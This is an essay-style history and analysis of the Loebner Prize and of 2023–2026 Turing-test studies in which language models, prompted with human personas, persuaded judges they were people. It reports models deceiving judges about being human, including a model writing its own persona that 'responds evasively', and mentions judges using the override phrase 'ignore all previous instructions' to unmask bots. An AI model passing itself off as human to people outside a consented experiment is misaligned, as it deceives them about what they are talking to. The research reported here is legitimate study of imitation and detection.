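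The organisers used a newspaper advertisement to recruit ten judges with no special knowledge of computing. They planned for six programs and four hidden humans, with about fifteen minutes for each conversation. But some of the rented computers failed, and the contest began almost two hours late with only two hidden humans. Shieber writes that the organisers cut each conversation to about seven minutes to meet the reporters' deadlines, while Epstein says that judges changed terminals about every thirteen minutes. Timestamps in the published excerpts span an hour and three-quarters, which is too long for eight seven-minute conversations unless each changeover took several minutes.

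The two humans came first and second. Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", came third and won $1,500 as the best program. Five of the ten judges classed it as human. Two judges did the same for a program about troubled relationships that Colby, the creator of PARRY, had entered, and one for a program posing as a seven-year-old. In total, judges mistook a program for a human in eight of 60 verdicts, or 13 percent. Three judges took the Shakespeare expert, Cynthia Clay, for a computer, at least one because she knew too much about Shakespeare.

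Shieber noticed that the breakdown had biased the scoring. Only two humans were left, so a judge who followed the instructions and placed one of them among the programs had to place a program among the humans. Epstein replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases. Even if both helped Weintraub, three judges mistook his program for a human without being forced to.

The audience did much better. Epstein collected forms from 77 people who followed the conversations on large screens, and only about 8 percent of those who classified PC Therapist took it for a human. He suggests that talking to each other helped them. Those who claimed expertise in computing ranked the programs much as everyone else did, which counts against Shieber's view that experts could readily spot the programs.

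### Why nonsense counted as success

"Whimsical conversation" is a style of talking that a program can use on any subject. When PC Therapist ignored a question or repeated the judge's words in a garbled form, its reply fit the label beside the terminal. When it happened to produce an apt remark, the judge could credit it with wit. Shieber calls the entry unfalsifiable because no reply could count against it, and he thinks Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole.

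Epstein compared the program to a jester, from whom people expect irrelevant answers. He told Discover (1992) that society also tolerates "wise men, poets, the mentally ill" and accepts them as human even when they talk nonsense. He later wrote that the program may have won "for the wrong reasons".

The rule against tricks protected the program too. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber pointed out that the rules barred this, so Weintraub suggested asking the same question several times, which the rules also barred.

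Epstein also credits the program's imitation of human typing, with pauses and corrections that also used up time. In one published excerpt, a judge needed more than five minutes to send PC Therapist four messages. Another judge sent five messages in under a minute and a half to a program whose topic was dry martinis, and found that it could not say what gin is made of.

In 1992 the committee tried to close the loophole by favouring programs with clear subjects, so Weintraub entered his under the topic "men vs. women". He won again, against only two other programs, and Education Week (1993) reports that several judges again took a program for a person. He won a third time in 1993. The whimsical label therefore can't fully explain his success, because his program's evasions also worked, at least against weak competition, when its topic gave no excuse for them.

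### Later rules and the unclaimed prizes

In 1995 the organisers dropped the limit on topics, which Loebner later called a "horrible rule" in *Letters* (2003), his reply to a magazine article about the contest. Judges could now ask trick questions and type gibberish. The programs did considerably worse than in earlier years, according to *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997). But the judges that year all worked in the computer industry, most of them as journalists, so it is impossible to say how much of the decline came from dropping the limit. Weintraub won a fourth time because the prize went to the best program, however badly it did.

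The rules on time changed several times, and not always in the direction of a harder test:

| From | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1991 | One topic per terminal, no trick questions, about seven minutes with each hidden party |
| 1995 | Any topic |
| 2003 | Five minutes with each hidden party |
| 2004 | More than 20 minutes with each pair of a program and a human |
| 2008 | Five minutes with each pair |
| 2010 | 25 minutes with each pair |
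| 2019 | Members of the public chat with programs they know to be programs, with no hidden humans |

The yearly prize was always separate from the prize for a full pass. Under the committee's original plan, the winner of a restricted contest received a bronze medal and a small sum. A program could win the $100,000 only in an unrestricted contest, and only if its median rank was at least as high as a hidden human's. Once a program won that prize, the contest would end.

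After the committee resigned, Loebner made the top prize harder to win by requiring programs to handle sound and images as well as text. In an email with the subject *Re: Turing Test question* (2001), he explained that Turing had intended a more general test than people recognised, and cited Turing's remarks about sense organs for machines. He had also argued for including robotics, but the committee had refused. Hutchens thought the sound and image requirement was so far beyond existing technology that it removed the main incentive to enter.

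The Loebner Prize offered a silver medal and $25,000 for passing a text-only test. The news site IOL reported in 2008 that a program would have to fool at least half the judges in a longer version of the test to win silver. The BBC's summary of the 2015 contest said the $100,000 prize was for fooling half the judges, but other accounts give that as the condition for silver, or as only part of the condition for gold.

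No program ever won the silver or the gold. The contest moved to Bletchley Park in 2014 and held its last Turing test there in 2018. In 2019 the organisers replaced the hidden humans and the small panel of questioners with a public exhibition of seventeen chatbots at Swansea. Steve Worswick's program Mitsuku won that year, for the fifth time, and the prize was defunct by 2020.

### Springs and aeroplanes

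Shieber thought that the contest was a mistake even apart from its rules, and compared it with a successful prize. In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a figure-eight course of half a mile. Paul MacCready's team won in 1977 with the Gossamer Condor. Shieber argued that the prize succeeded because it had a clear purpose, to attract people to a field in which nobody was working, and because the task was just beyond existing technology. Engineers already understood the aerodynamics, materials and physiology, and the winners had to combine that knowledge. By contrast, nobody ever won a prize that a Paris newspaper offered for a human-powered flight to Versailles and back, at a time when the winning flight in another contest covered one metre.

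He then imagines a da Vinci prize, founded in 1492 for the highest human-powered flight, with a contest and a winner every year. A clever man wins the first contest with big springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the wing in the twelve months before the next contest, so every competitor builds bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress in human flight. In his speech after the 1991 contest, Epstein had likewise concluded that little had changed in AI in the 25 years since ELIZA.

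Shieber argued that work which eventually leads to flight may not raise the height of a jump at all. Leonardo's study of birds and anatomy would have won no prize. An annual contest therefore rewards the wrong work, and its results lead people to think that the useful work has failed. After Weintraub's second win, Shieber added a postscript saying that "bigger springs had prevailed."

Another difference between the two prizes supports his case. Kremer paid only for a flight that met a fixed standard, while the imagined da Vinci prize goes to whoever jumps highest. Loebner offered both a gold medal with a fixed standard and a bronze medal for the best entry. The gold was out of reach, so in practice programmers competed for the bronze.

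Shieber proposed replacing the contest with an occasional prize for important discoveries, chosen by a committee of experts. Loebner answered in *Why a Loebner Prize* that his main aim had been to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed for decades but never held. He was not worried that the early winners were primitive, because their faults gave others a reason to enter. He replied to Shieber's point about springs that a guaranteed yearly prize gives competitors time for long-term work. He also suggested that research on springs might have accidentally led to something useful, such as a more comfortable coach for Mozart, who had complained of a sore backside after riding to Vienna. Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003) also quotes him as saying that he looked forward to "The Shieber Prize".

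Loebner was right that a dependable prize draws people in. Richard Wallace, whose chatbot ALICE won in 2000, 2001 and 2004, said in Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003) that the annual prize had certainly motivated him. But ALICE chose its replies from a very long list of prepared answers, so Wallace is also a good example of the competitors Shieber compared to people building bigger springs. Loebner's argument about long-term work is weak, because a competitor who spends ten years on a better approach gets nothing from the nine prizes that others win in the meantime. Shieber's forecast also held up well, since the language models that later met the parity standard came from research unrelated to the contest.

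### Minsky, Dennett and the committee's resignation

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was much ruder. In 1995 he posted a message to two online discussion groups calling the contest an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign" and offering $100 to the first person who got Loebner to revoke the prize. According to Salon, Loebner reasoned that since he would end the contest only when a program won the gold medal, Minsky would then owe the winner $100. He announced that Minsky was now a co-sponsor. The joke did not answer the charge that the contest was unproductive.

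Dennett and the AI researcher Danny Bobrow tried to reform the contest by proposing a qualifying round, modelled on the compulsory figures that ice skaters once had to trace before their free programme. Programs would have to work out what a pronoun refers to, or follow an argument with an unstated premise. Only those that did well would go on to the public show. By Dennett's account, Loebner rejected the idea without considering it, and Dennett resigned. The other members left too.

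Dennett told Salon by email that serious laboratories stayed away because a team that had spent years on a program that really understood language could lose to a hobbyist, since the rules didn't allow judges to test the programs hard. He compared it to entering a Ferrari in a race to the foot of a mountain, which the first car to drive over the cliff would win. In his foreword to Epstein and colleagues' book, he still called the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of the Turing test, though he thought it had produced important and unexpected observations.

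Loebner could reasonably have objected to Dennett's proposal. Turing asked for a conversation, with no grammar exam beforehand, and a judge who is free to ask about pronouns, as judges were from 1995, can test them in the conversation itself. Loebner told Harnad in 2001 that he had tried to make the contest as "pure" a Turing test as possible, and in 2003 he asked his critics how it still differed from what Turing described. Harnad thought that a test of this kind cannot be a single evening's game about fooling some of the people some of the time.

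In 2007 Loebner screened programs with questions that resembled Dennett's idea. He asked, for example, what a hammer is for and whether a train or a plane is faster, and he checked whether a program remembered what someone had said earlier. But programs did not have to answer sensibly to be accepted.

### What the contest measured

A score can fail to reflect what it is supposed to measure in two ways. One is poor measurement, where the score tracks the property badly, but people still want the property and would welcome a better score. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too low is an example. The other is goal substitution, where people work to improve the score until it replaces the property as their goal, as when a dieter leans on the sink to lower the reading instead of losing weight.

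Goodhart's law explains how the second fault arises. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Here, the regularity is that people who can keep up a sensible conversation usually understand what they are talking about. A prize puts pressure on it because programmers can win by imitating the conversation without the understanding. The contest may have made the regularity less reliable for machines, but it was already unreliable in the 1960s, when ELIZA impressed people without any prize.

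The clearest evidence of what entrants optimised for comes from a paper that Hutchens, an Australian programmer, wrote before his program HeX won the contest of April 1996. He gave himself the month of February to build a program that could win, and said that if it did, there was something wrong with the contest. He studied the transcripts of all the earlier contests and found that programs gave themselves away most by repeating themselves word for word, and that long replies seemed more human than short ones. HeX therefore never used the same prepared reply twice. It first looked for a keyword with a stock answer, then checked for common trick questions, for which Hutchens had written jokes. If both failed, it tried a module that strung words together at random around the judge's keywords. If that produced nothing suitable, it put the judge's phrase into one of hundreds of templates.

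Hutchens also describes the experience of Thomas Whalen, who won in 1994 under the topic rule. For 1995, Whalen wrote a character who cleaned offices at night, read no newspapers and was afraid of losing his job. The program admitted when it did not understand. Whalen found that judges had little patience with "I don't know" and preferred an irrelevant remark, and he blamed his loss to Weintraub on his refusal to use such remarks. If he was right, judges scored a program lower for admitting ignorance than for hiding it, which is strong evidence that the contest pushed programs away from understanding.

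The prize is weaker evidence about what the entrants believed. Hutchens called his programs "glorious hacks" and said he was entering for fame and fortune, so he never confused the score with intelligence. Weintraub came closer when he advertised PC Therapist as the "first to pass the Turing Test". Dennett demanded on the committee's behalf that he stop and threatened a lawsuit, and Weintraub apparently complied.

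The committee's conduct fits poor measurement. Its members knew that their test was weak, did not award the $100,000 for winning it, and resigned when they could not improve it. Even the museum that hosted the first contest kept the word "Restricted" in its headline, *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (The Computer Museum, 1992). Loebner's conduct is harder to classify. He told Salon that he had been "adamant" that the contest must happen every year, and he refused to postpone it for the sake of a better test. This looks like goal substitution, with the yearly event as the new goal. But he also let the judges ask anything and made the top prize harder to win, and someone who cared only about the event had no reason to do either.

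One could test for poor measurement by comparing the rankings with an independent test of understanding, or by checking whether different judges produce the same ranking. For the 2011 contest, the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* page announced a panel of pupils aged 12 to 14 in addition to the adult panel. The adults ranked Rosette first and Tutor last out of four programs, while the pupils ranked Tutor joint first and Rosette last. With so few judges this could be chance, or the pupils may have talked about different things, but a ranking that changes this much between panels is a poor guide to the programs' abilities.

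Evidence of goal substitution would have to show the programs' scores rising from year to year while their understanding stayed the same. Loebner's screening questions could have provided a measure of understanding if organisers had asked the same kinds of question every year and published the results beside the judges' rankings. The winners' ranks alone are useless for this purpose because they depend on the other programs and on the humans, and because the time limit kept changing.

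PC Therapist scored 50 percent in 1991, well above the 30 percent mark and Eugene's score in 2014, and its judges had no "unsure" box. Nobody on the committee called this a pass. With ten judges, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 19 to 81 percent, and the topic rule would have made the claim absurd in any case. When Reading hosted the contest in 2008, there were two pass marks. Loebner's silver medal required a program to fool half the judges, while Warwick and Shah used 30 percent.

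## Language models tested against real people, 2023 to 2026

By 2023 language models could talk about almost any subject, and researchers began testing them on far more people than the Loebner Prize or the Reading events had recruited. An early test was "Human or Not", an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or a language model playing a persona. Wellyanto and colleagues report that players identified their partner correctly in 68 percent of all games and in 60 percent of games against a bot. Players failed to identify the bot in the other 40 percent, which would clear the 30 percent mark.

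The cognitive scientist Cameron Jones and colleagues then ran a controlled single test with a five-minute limit. According to Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time and the newer GPT-4o 77 percent of the time. Judges in a single test can call as many parties human as they like, so 50 percent has no special meaning, even though 54 percent looks like a pass under the parity standard. The better comparison is with real people. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that judges took real people for human 67 percent of the time and ELIZA 22 percent of the time.

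These rates allow a rough forecast of a paired test. Suppose that each conversation leaves the judge with an impression of how human the other party is, that these impressions follow bell curves of equal width for people and machines, and that a judge who sees two parties picks the one with the stronger impression. Then

P(judge picks the human) = Φ((z(H) − z(M)) / √2)

where H and M are the rates at which judges call the human and the machine human in single tests, z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, and Φ converts it back. For GPT-4, with 67 and 54 percent, the result is about 60 percent. A machine that "more than half the judges" took for human would still lose three games in five against a real person. For ELIZA the formula predicts that judges would choose the program 20 percent of the time, close to the 23 percent that it later scored.

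The formula probably overestimates how well the machine would do, because it ignores that the judge can ask both parties the same question and compare their answers. In two earlier paired tests of older language models, including the one at the University of Canterbury, judges identified the machine more than 90 percent of the time.

### The San Diego experiment

Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran their paired test at the University of California San Diego, released the results in March 2025 and published them in a journal in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as hidden human. The judge chatted with both parties on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to choose one as the human, with no "unsure" option, rate their confidence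 and give a reason. The hidden humans' job, unlike in 2014, was to convince the judge that they were human.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, each with and without instructions to play a persona. The baselines were ELIZA and GPT-4o without a persona. The table shows how often judges mistook the machine for the human in the 1,023 games.

| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall, as published |
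|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | 21% |

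Before collecting the data, the researchers registered the parity standard as their criterion, with a significance test to decide whether judges had beaten chance. Under this rule, judges who paid no attention would also score 50 percent and pass every machine. ELIZA served as a check against this problem. Both groups identified it far more often than chance, so the judges could at least notice a bad imitation.

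Llama 3.1 with the persona met the standard in both groups. Undergraduates chose it over the real person only 45 percent of the time, but random guessing would produce a result that low about one time in five. Judges in both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person significantly more often than chance, which is stronger evidence for a pass than a failure to find a difference.

GPT-4.5 would almost certainly pass Turing's own criterion too. Nobody ran the man-woman game for comparison, but GPT-4.5 would fail only if men fooled interrogators in more than about 73 percent of games, which would mean that interrogators usually picked the man over the actual woman. In 1952 Turing said machines would need at least a hundred years to stand a chance with no questions barred, but they reached that point after 73 years, at least in a five-minute game.

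GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 also met the standard in the fifteen-minute replication. Judges could not stop early, and the median conversation grew to 22 messages. Judges chose ELIZA as the human in only 17 percent of its games. Those who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

### What the 30 percent mark would have passed

Under the 2014 rule of 30 percent, four of the six systems would have passed overall instead of two. The additional two are GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1, both without the persona. Yet judges correctly identified GPT-4.5 without the persona as the machine in 91 of 141 games, a result that guessing would produce less than once in a thousand experiments. The undergraduates were right about these two systems nearly three times out of four, and on their verdicts alone both systems would have narrowly missed 30 percent.

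ELIZA, whose method dates from the 1960s, also came close. Among the online workers it needed 22 wins out of 73 and got 20. Four undecided judges would have been enough if the score sheet had offered an "unsure" box and counted it in the machine's favour, since about two of them would otherwise have guessed right. In a contest with 30 judges, like the one at the Royal Society, a program with ELIZA's success rate among the online workers would clear the mark about 29 percent of the time, and one with its overall rate about 14 percent of the time.

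Whether a model meets the stricter standard also depends on the number of games. Among the online workers, GPT-4.5 without the persona scored 42 percent over 76 games. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 32 to 53 percent, so the score is not significantly below half and counts as a pass in that group. The model no longer passes when the two groups are pooled. Jones and Bergen therefore write that the models did not robustly pass without the persona.

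### The persona prompt

In the persona prompt, Jones and Bergen instructed the model to act as a 19-year-old who is introverted, follows internet culture and uses slang. They had tried five prompts on seven models in an exploratory study and kept the best performers. The prompt without the persona still explained that the model was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also included recent news, the rules given to the human players and facts that those players would share, such as the pay or the current psychology courses. Adding the character and style raised GPT-4.5's result from 36 to 73 percent.

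Eugene and GPT-4.5 both played a young, casual character who was designed to win and whose short answers and ignorance seemed natural. But Eugene's persona hid a lack of ability, while GPT-4.5's hid knowledge and writing skill that could have given it away. Turing had allowed a similar disguise, in which the machine deliberately gets sums wrong.

The hidden humans also matched the persona better, at least in the undergraduate group. The students were 21 on average, so the judges were comparing a fake 19-year-old with real people of nearly the same age, and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. The student judges did better than the online workers, who averaged 39, but still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students in 69 percent of games.

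Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't explain a pass in a paired test. A machine can lose because of a trivial slip, but to win it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This is a good argument against the kind of excuse that helped Eugene, because a judge who thinks "perhaps this is an odd teenager" still has to decide that the real person in the other window is the machine. But it goes too far as a general rule, because whether tricks suffice depends on what judges look for. Colby's RANDOM-PARRY did about as well as real patients because psychiatrists expected incoherence from both.

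ELIZA's poor score is better evidence, since it shows that simple tricks were not enough with these judges. But ELIZA had neither slang nor a teenage character, and the experiment did not include a scripted chatbot with the same persona, which would have been a fairer control. GPT-4o's score is another reason for caution, because judges chose it no more often than ELIZA even though it is a much better conversationalist. Some judges who picked ELIZA said that it was sarcastic, or that an AI wouldn't be so rude. They expected a chatbot to be polite, and ELIZA benefited from not fitting that expectation.

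Another objection is that the researchers did part of the machine's work by writing the prompt. They reply that every program needs instructions, that a model without any would admit to being an AI, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. These points are true and settle whether the whole system passed, but they don't show that the model could have worked out the right character alone. Bergen makes this distinction in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, where he suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to figure out how to do so.

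Kabbach had predicted this kind of trouble. He thought language models were unlikely to pass because Turing's test targets average intelligence, including ordinary mistakes, while developers build the models to give exceptional answers. He allowed that new training data could change this, but thought that finding the right mistakes would be a serious scientific challenge. For a short chat, a page of instructions at most turned out to be enough. His other complaint has held up better. He argued that people in the game act as they think a normal person should, so the machine competes with their idea of normal behavior.

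That may partly explain why GPT-4.5 beat the humans, a strange result for a test of indistinguishability. A judge who reversed every verdict would have identified GPT-4.5 correctly 73 percent of the time. Strictly speaking, then, it was distinguishable from the humans, though judges usually mislabelled them. Jones and Bergen answer that people differ too, and that one real person paired with another might also win most games. They add that the humans might have drawn level if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

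### Which questions worked

Judges made small talk in 61 percent of games. In half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and in 19 percent they asked outright whether the other party was human. Only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the main kind in Turing's sample dialogues.

Judges were right most often when they typed something strange, such as random keystrokes, or tried a "jailbreak", for instance by telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions. The first Loebner contest had banned gibberish. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. The researchers suggest that models are trained on so much text about falling in love or feeling the wind that they can easily write about such experiences. These are correlations, and few judges used the successful methods. A judge who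 thinks of trying a jailbreak may also be better at other parts of the test. The undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions than the online workers, but they were also more accurate with nearly every type of question, which suggests that the judges differed as well as their questions.

Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing writing style (27 percent of cases) or the flow of the conversation (23 percent). Correct verdicts were associated with two other reasons. One was how a party handled questions, such as always asking one back, which was Eugene's habit in 2014. The other was missing knowledge. Judges tended to be right when they chose a party as human because it didn't know something "any AI should know". Eugene's persona existed to excuse the program's ignorance, but by 2025 ignorance had become a fairly good sign that a party was human.

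### Differences that judges miss

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two ways a machine can pass under the parity standard. Its text may contain no clues to its source, in which case no judge could do better than chance, or it may contain clues that the judge fails to use.

Their comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5 shows some of both. A statistical classifier distinguished GPT-4's written answers from people's with 98 percent accuracy and did slightly worse with GPT-5's, so the newer answers were somewhat more human. People's scores fell much further from GPT-4 to GPT-5, by over 40 percent for finding the machine's answer and by about 75 percent for finding the human's. They still treated long answers as a sign of a machine, which had worked for GPT-4, but GPT-5's answers were not longer than people's. Frequent chatbot users had stopped doing this, at least when they were looking for the machine.

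Nobody had told the models to imitate a person in these answers. *Inverse Turing Bench* comes closer to Turing's game because it gives machine judges 557 pairs of conversations from the San Diego experiment. The original human judges were correct on 55 percent of these pairs, compared with 78 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 76 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on the probability a language model assigns to the wording, reached 89 percent when given only the hidden parties' messages.

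The persona affected these judges very differently:

| Judge | Correct, no persona | Correct, with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Human judges | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. So the persona hid the machine from people and language models, which judge a message by its meaning and tone, but did not remove the statistical traces that GPTZero detects. GPTZero identified ELIZA as a machine only 59 percent of the time, while both language models did so every time. The newer models may have had an unfair advantage over the human judges, since their developers trained them after the tested models came out, possibly on text that those models wrote.

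Word probabilities and commas are not signs of thought, so these clues don't invalidate the pass. But the San Diego result doesn't show that GPT-4.5 writes as people do.

In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) also found, in a much larger collection of 72,191 tests, that simple classifiers separated people from machines better than human judges did. In most of the tests, however, only the classifiers had been trained for the task. Skill at imitation had little relation to scores on ordinary AI benchmarks, which fits GPT-4o's failure to beat ELIZA. Most of the tests showed judges a fixed answer or conversation. In the live ones, judges told GPT-3.5 from a person every time, but could no longer do so with a version of Llama 3 that had its safeguards disabled.

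### A test in Finnish

The San Diego results come from English speakers in the United States and from a prompt that researchers had selected. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, changed both. They registered in advance a prediction that Finnish judges would catch the machine. They reasoned that models learn from far less Finnish than English and that everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In earlier research on people imitating people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country found it hard to pass as members of the majority.

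They also let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona, by describing the experiment to it and asking for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The resulting prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, has an imperfect memory, and may forget details, change opinion or "respond evasively". This persona used many of the techniques that Weizenbaum, Colby and Veselov had worked out by hand. That weakens the objection that people must design the character, though the model's training data presumably included a good deal about the test.

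In May 2026, 36 people completed games with no time limit, which lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The judge sent each question to both hidden parties and saw the two answers together. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right (47 percent), 16 were wrong and three were undecided, so the prediction failed and the model met the parity standard.

With so few games, this is weak evidence of equality. Leaving out the undecided judges, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of correct verdicts runs from about 35 to 68 percent, so Finnish judges may be right as often as two times in three. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was, so that length wouldn't give it away, and this may have helped the model.

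In 23 exchanges, a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. Two of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. One judge chose an answer because it lacked a comma and used a spoken verb form, passing over a more specific one that advised a ten-year-old to buy Bitcoin at 18. Judges did better when they looked for known weaknesses of language models or for signs of a personal history. Language had been the most reliable clue in the earlier research, where the imitators were human, but it no longer worked when the imitators were machines.

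### Groups, voices and friends

Judges still do well in some settings. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people joined group discussions with language models and told people from machines with 72 percent accuracy. The machines' messages were on average more than three times as long as the people's, a clue that the Finnish design had removed. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested systems that converse by voice, human judges were 73 percent accurate. Machine judges did worse than people in both studies, unlike in written chat between two parties. Neither finding contradicts the San Diego result, because the format and the systems were different, but a model that passes in one kind of conversation may not pass in another.

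In all these tests, the machine could pose as any person, and the judges were strangers. Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether a system could pass for a particular person. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro one researcher's personality test, a short autobiography and an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations. The system competed against the researcher himself in 20 rounds and against a friend pretending to be him in another ten. The judges, also friends of his, picked the system in seven of those ten, a result that guessing could easily produce.

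The rules helped the system. Players had to discuss a set problem, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask what someone had given them for a birthday, a question that would have ended most games at once. The judges also believed that only people were playing, as PARRY's interviewers had, though six of the 20 said afterwards that they had suspected an AI. The task was hard even when all the players were human. In a separate series of 30 rounds with a human impersonator, judges who knew both players identified the right one only 17 times.

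The friends who caught the system usually complained that it overdid the man's style rather than getting it wrong. It used the same pair of emojis in message after message, opened three messages with the same greeting, and wrote "let's gooooo" early in the conversation, though the real man usually saves it for the end.

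## The AI effect: standards raised after machines meet them

In October 2025, six months after Jones and Bergen released their results, speakers at two conferences on the seventy-fifth anniversary of Turing's paper called his test meaningless or out of date. They may have been right, but the timing looks suspicious. AI researchers have complained since the 1970s that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, a tendency now known as the AI effect.

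### Where the complaint comes from

O'Toole (2024) dates versions of the complaint back to 1971 in *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Pamela McCorduck gave the fullest early version in *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of AI. She wrote that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking".

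McCorduck believed that programs already thought, though mostly not in the way people do, because she counted making difficult judgments and acting on them as thinking. But she saw bias on both sides of the dispute. In her chapter on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the field's bitterest critic, she describes him as a committed man who finds only what he expects to find, and adds that scientists with the opposite commitment do the same.

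The best-known slogan for the AI effect comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler writes in *CV*, a page on his website, that his actual words, around 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they have to say that anything a machine or an animal can do is not intelligence.

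Hofstadter's wording is about which problems belong to a field of research. O'Toole gives the example of programs for algebra and calculus, an early goal of AI that became part of algorithm design once researchers had made enough progress. People can reclassify a program in this way without belittling it. Tesler's wording is a more serious accusation, that people change their idea of intelligence to exclude machines.

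### Turing's remark about explanation

Turing gave a reason for this before he proposed his test. In "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept", the last section of his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one had worked out its rules.

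In the same report, Turing observed that playing chess against a machine feels like pitting one's wits against "something alive". Gonçalves takes this as evidence that Turing already knew of what later writers called the ELIZA effect, in which people read intelligence into a simple program. Gonçalves calls the AI effect, in which people deny intelligence to a capable program, its "conceptual dual", and thinks it is one reason Turing wanted judges who were not experts on machines, since experts would be tempted to explain away the machine's performance.

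Turing's remark doesn't settle which of the two observers is right. An explanation of how a machine works counts against its intelligence when it reveals a shortcut that works on the test and fails elsewhere. Readers who learned ELIZA's rules had good reason to stop admiring it, because they could see that the program would fail as soon as a conversation required any knowledge. But an explanation alone proves little, since a complete account of the brain would also explain and predict what people do, and few would conclude that people are unintelligent.

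### What the experiments found

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin looked for a related effect in the general public in five studies with 5,111 people, published in 2023. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they got the idea when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players of the board game Go. They noticed that people discussing the news soon turned to what AI still couldn't do.

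Santoro and Monin listed twenty human attributes. People share ten of them with AI, such as using language, using logic and recognising faces, while the other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. About 800 others then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each of the twenty attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential. In a later study, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

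The researchers had also expected people who read about AI to rate the shared attributes as less essential, but these participants didn't. This part of the prediction was closest to McCorduck's complaint. The critics she described said that playing checkers was not thinking after all, whereas these participants considered logic as essential as the control group did and only gave more weight to other attributes.

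The ratings were also about being human rather than being intelligent. Someone can believe that love is essential to being human and still accept that a program without it is intelligent. No participant set a standard, saw a machine meet it and then changed it. Santoro and Monin note in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that they collected the data in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They wonder whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened.

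*Moving the Goal Posts* comes closer to showing a change of standards, but in art. After the release of ChatGPT, people in Reddit's art forums and reviewers on the art website Artnet gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI. In a preregistered experiment, people who rated an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one gave such criteria more weight in rating the human-made one than people who saw only human work.

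The criteria did shift in this case, and some of the evidence comes from published critics. But these were criteria for good art, and there can be a sound reason to change those. If a machine can easily produce a polished surface, polish is weaker evidence of a sculptor's skill. The experiment is better evidence than the comparison over time, because much else happened to art and its critics after ChatGPT came out.

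None of this shows that AI researchers redefine intelligence when a machine succeeds. Testing that would mean having researchers write down which results would convince them, waiting for a machine to achieve one, and then asking the same people again. The Kurzweil–Kapor wager is roughly such a test with two people.

### Chess and Go

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. In *Book Review*, an article on Clive Thompson's *Smarter Than You Think*, Isaacson writes that the win was considered a major milestone for AI but "probably shouldn't have been". Programmers can translate the rules of chess into algorithms, and a fast enough computer can then work through billions of possible moves, which is not how a human player thinks.

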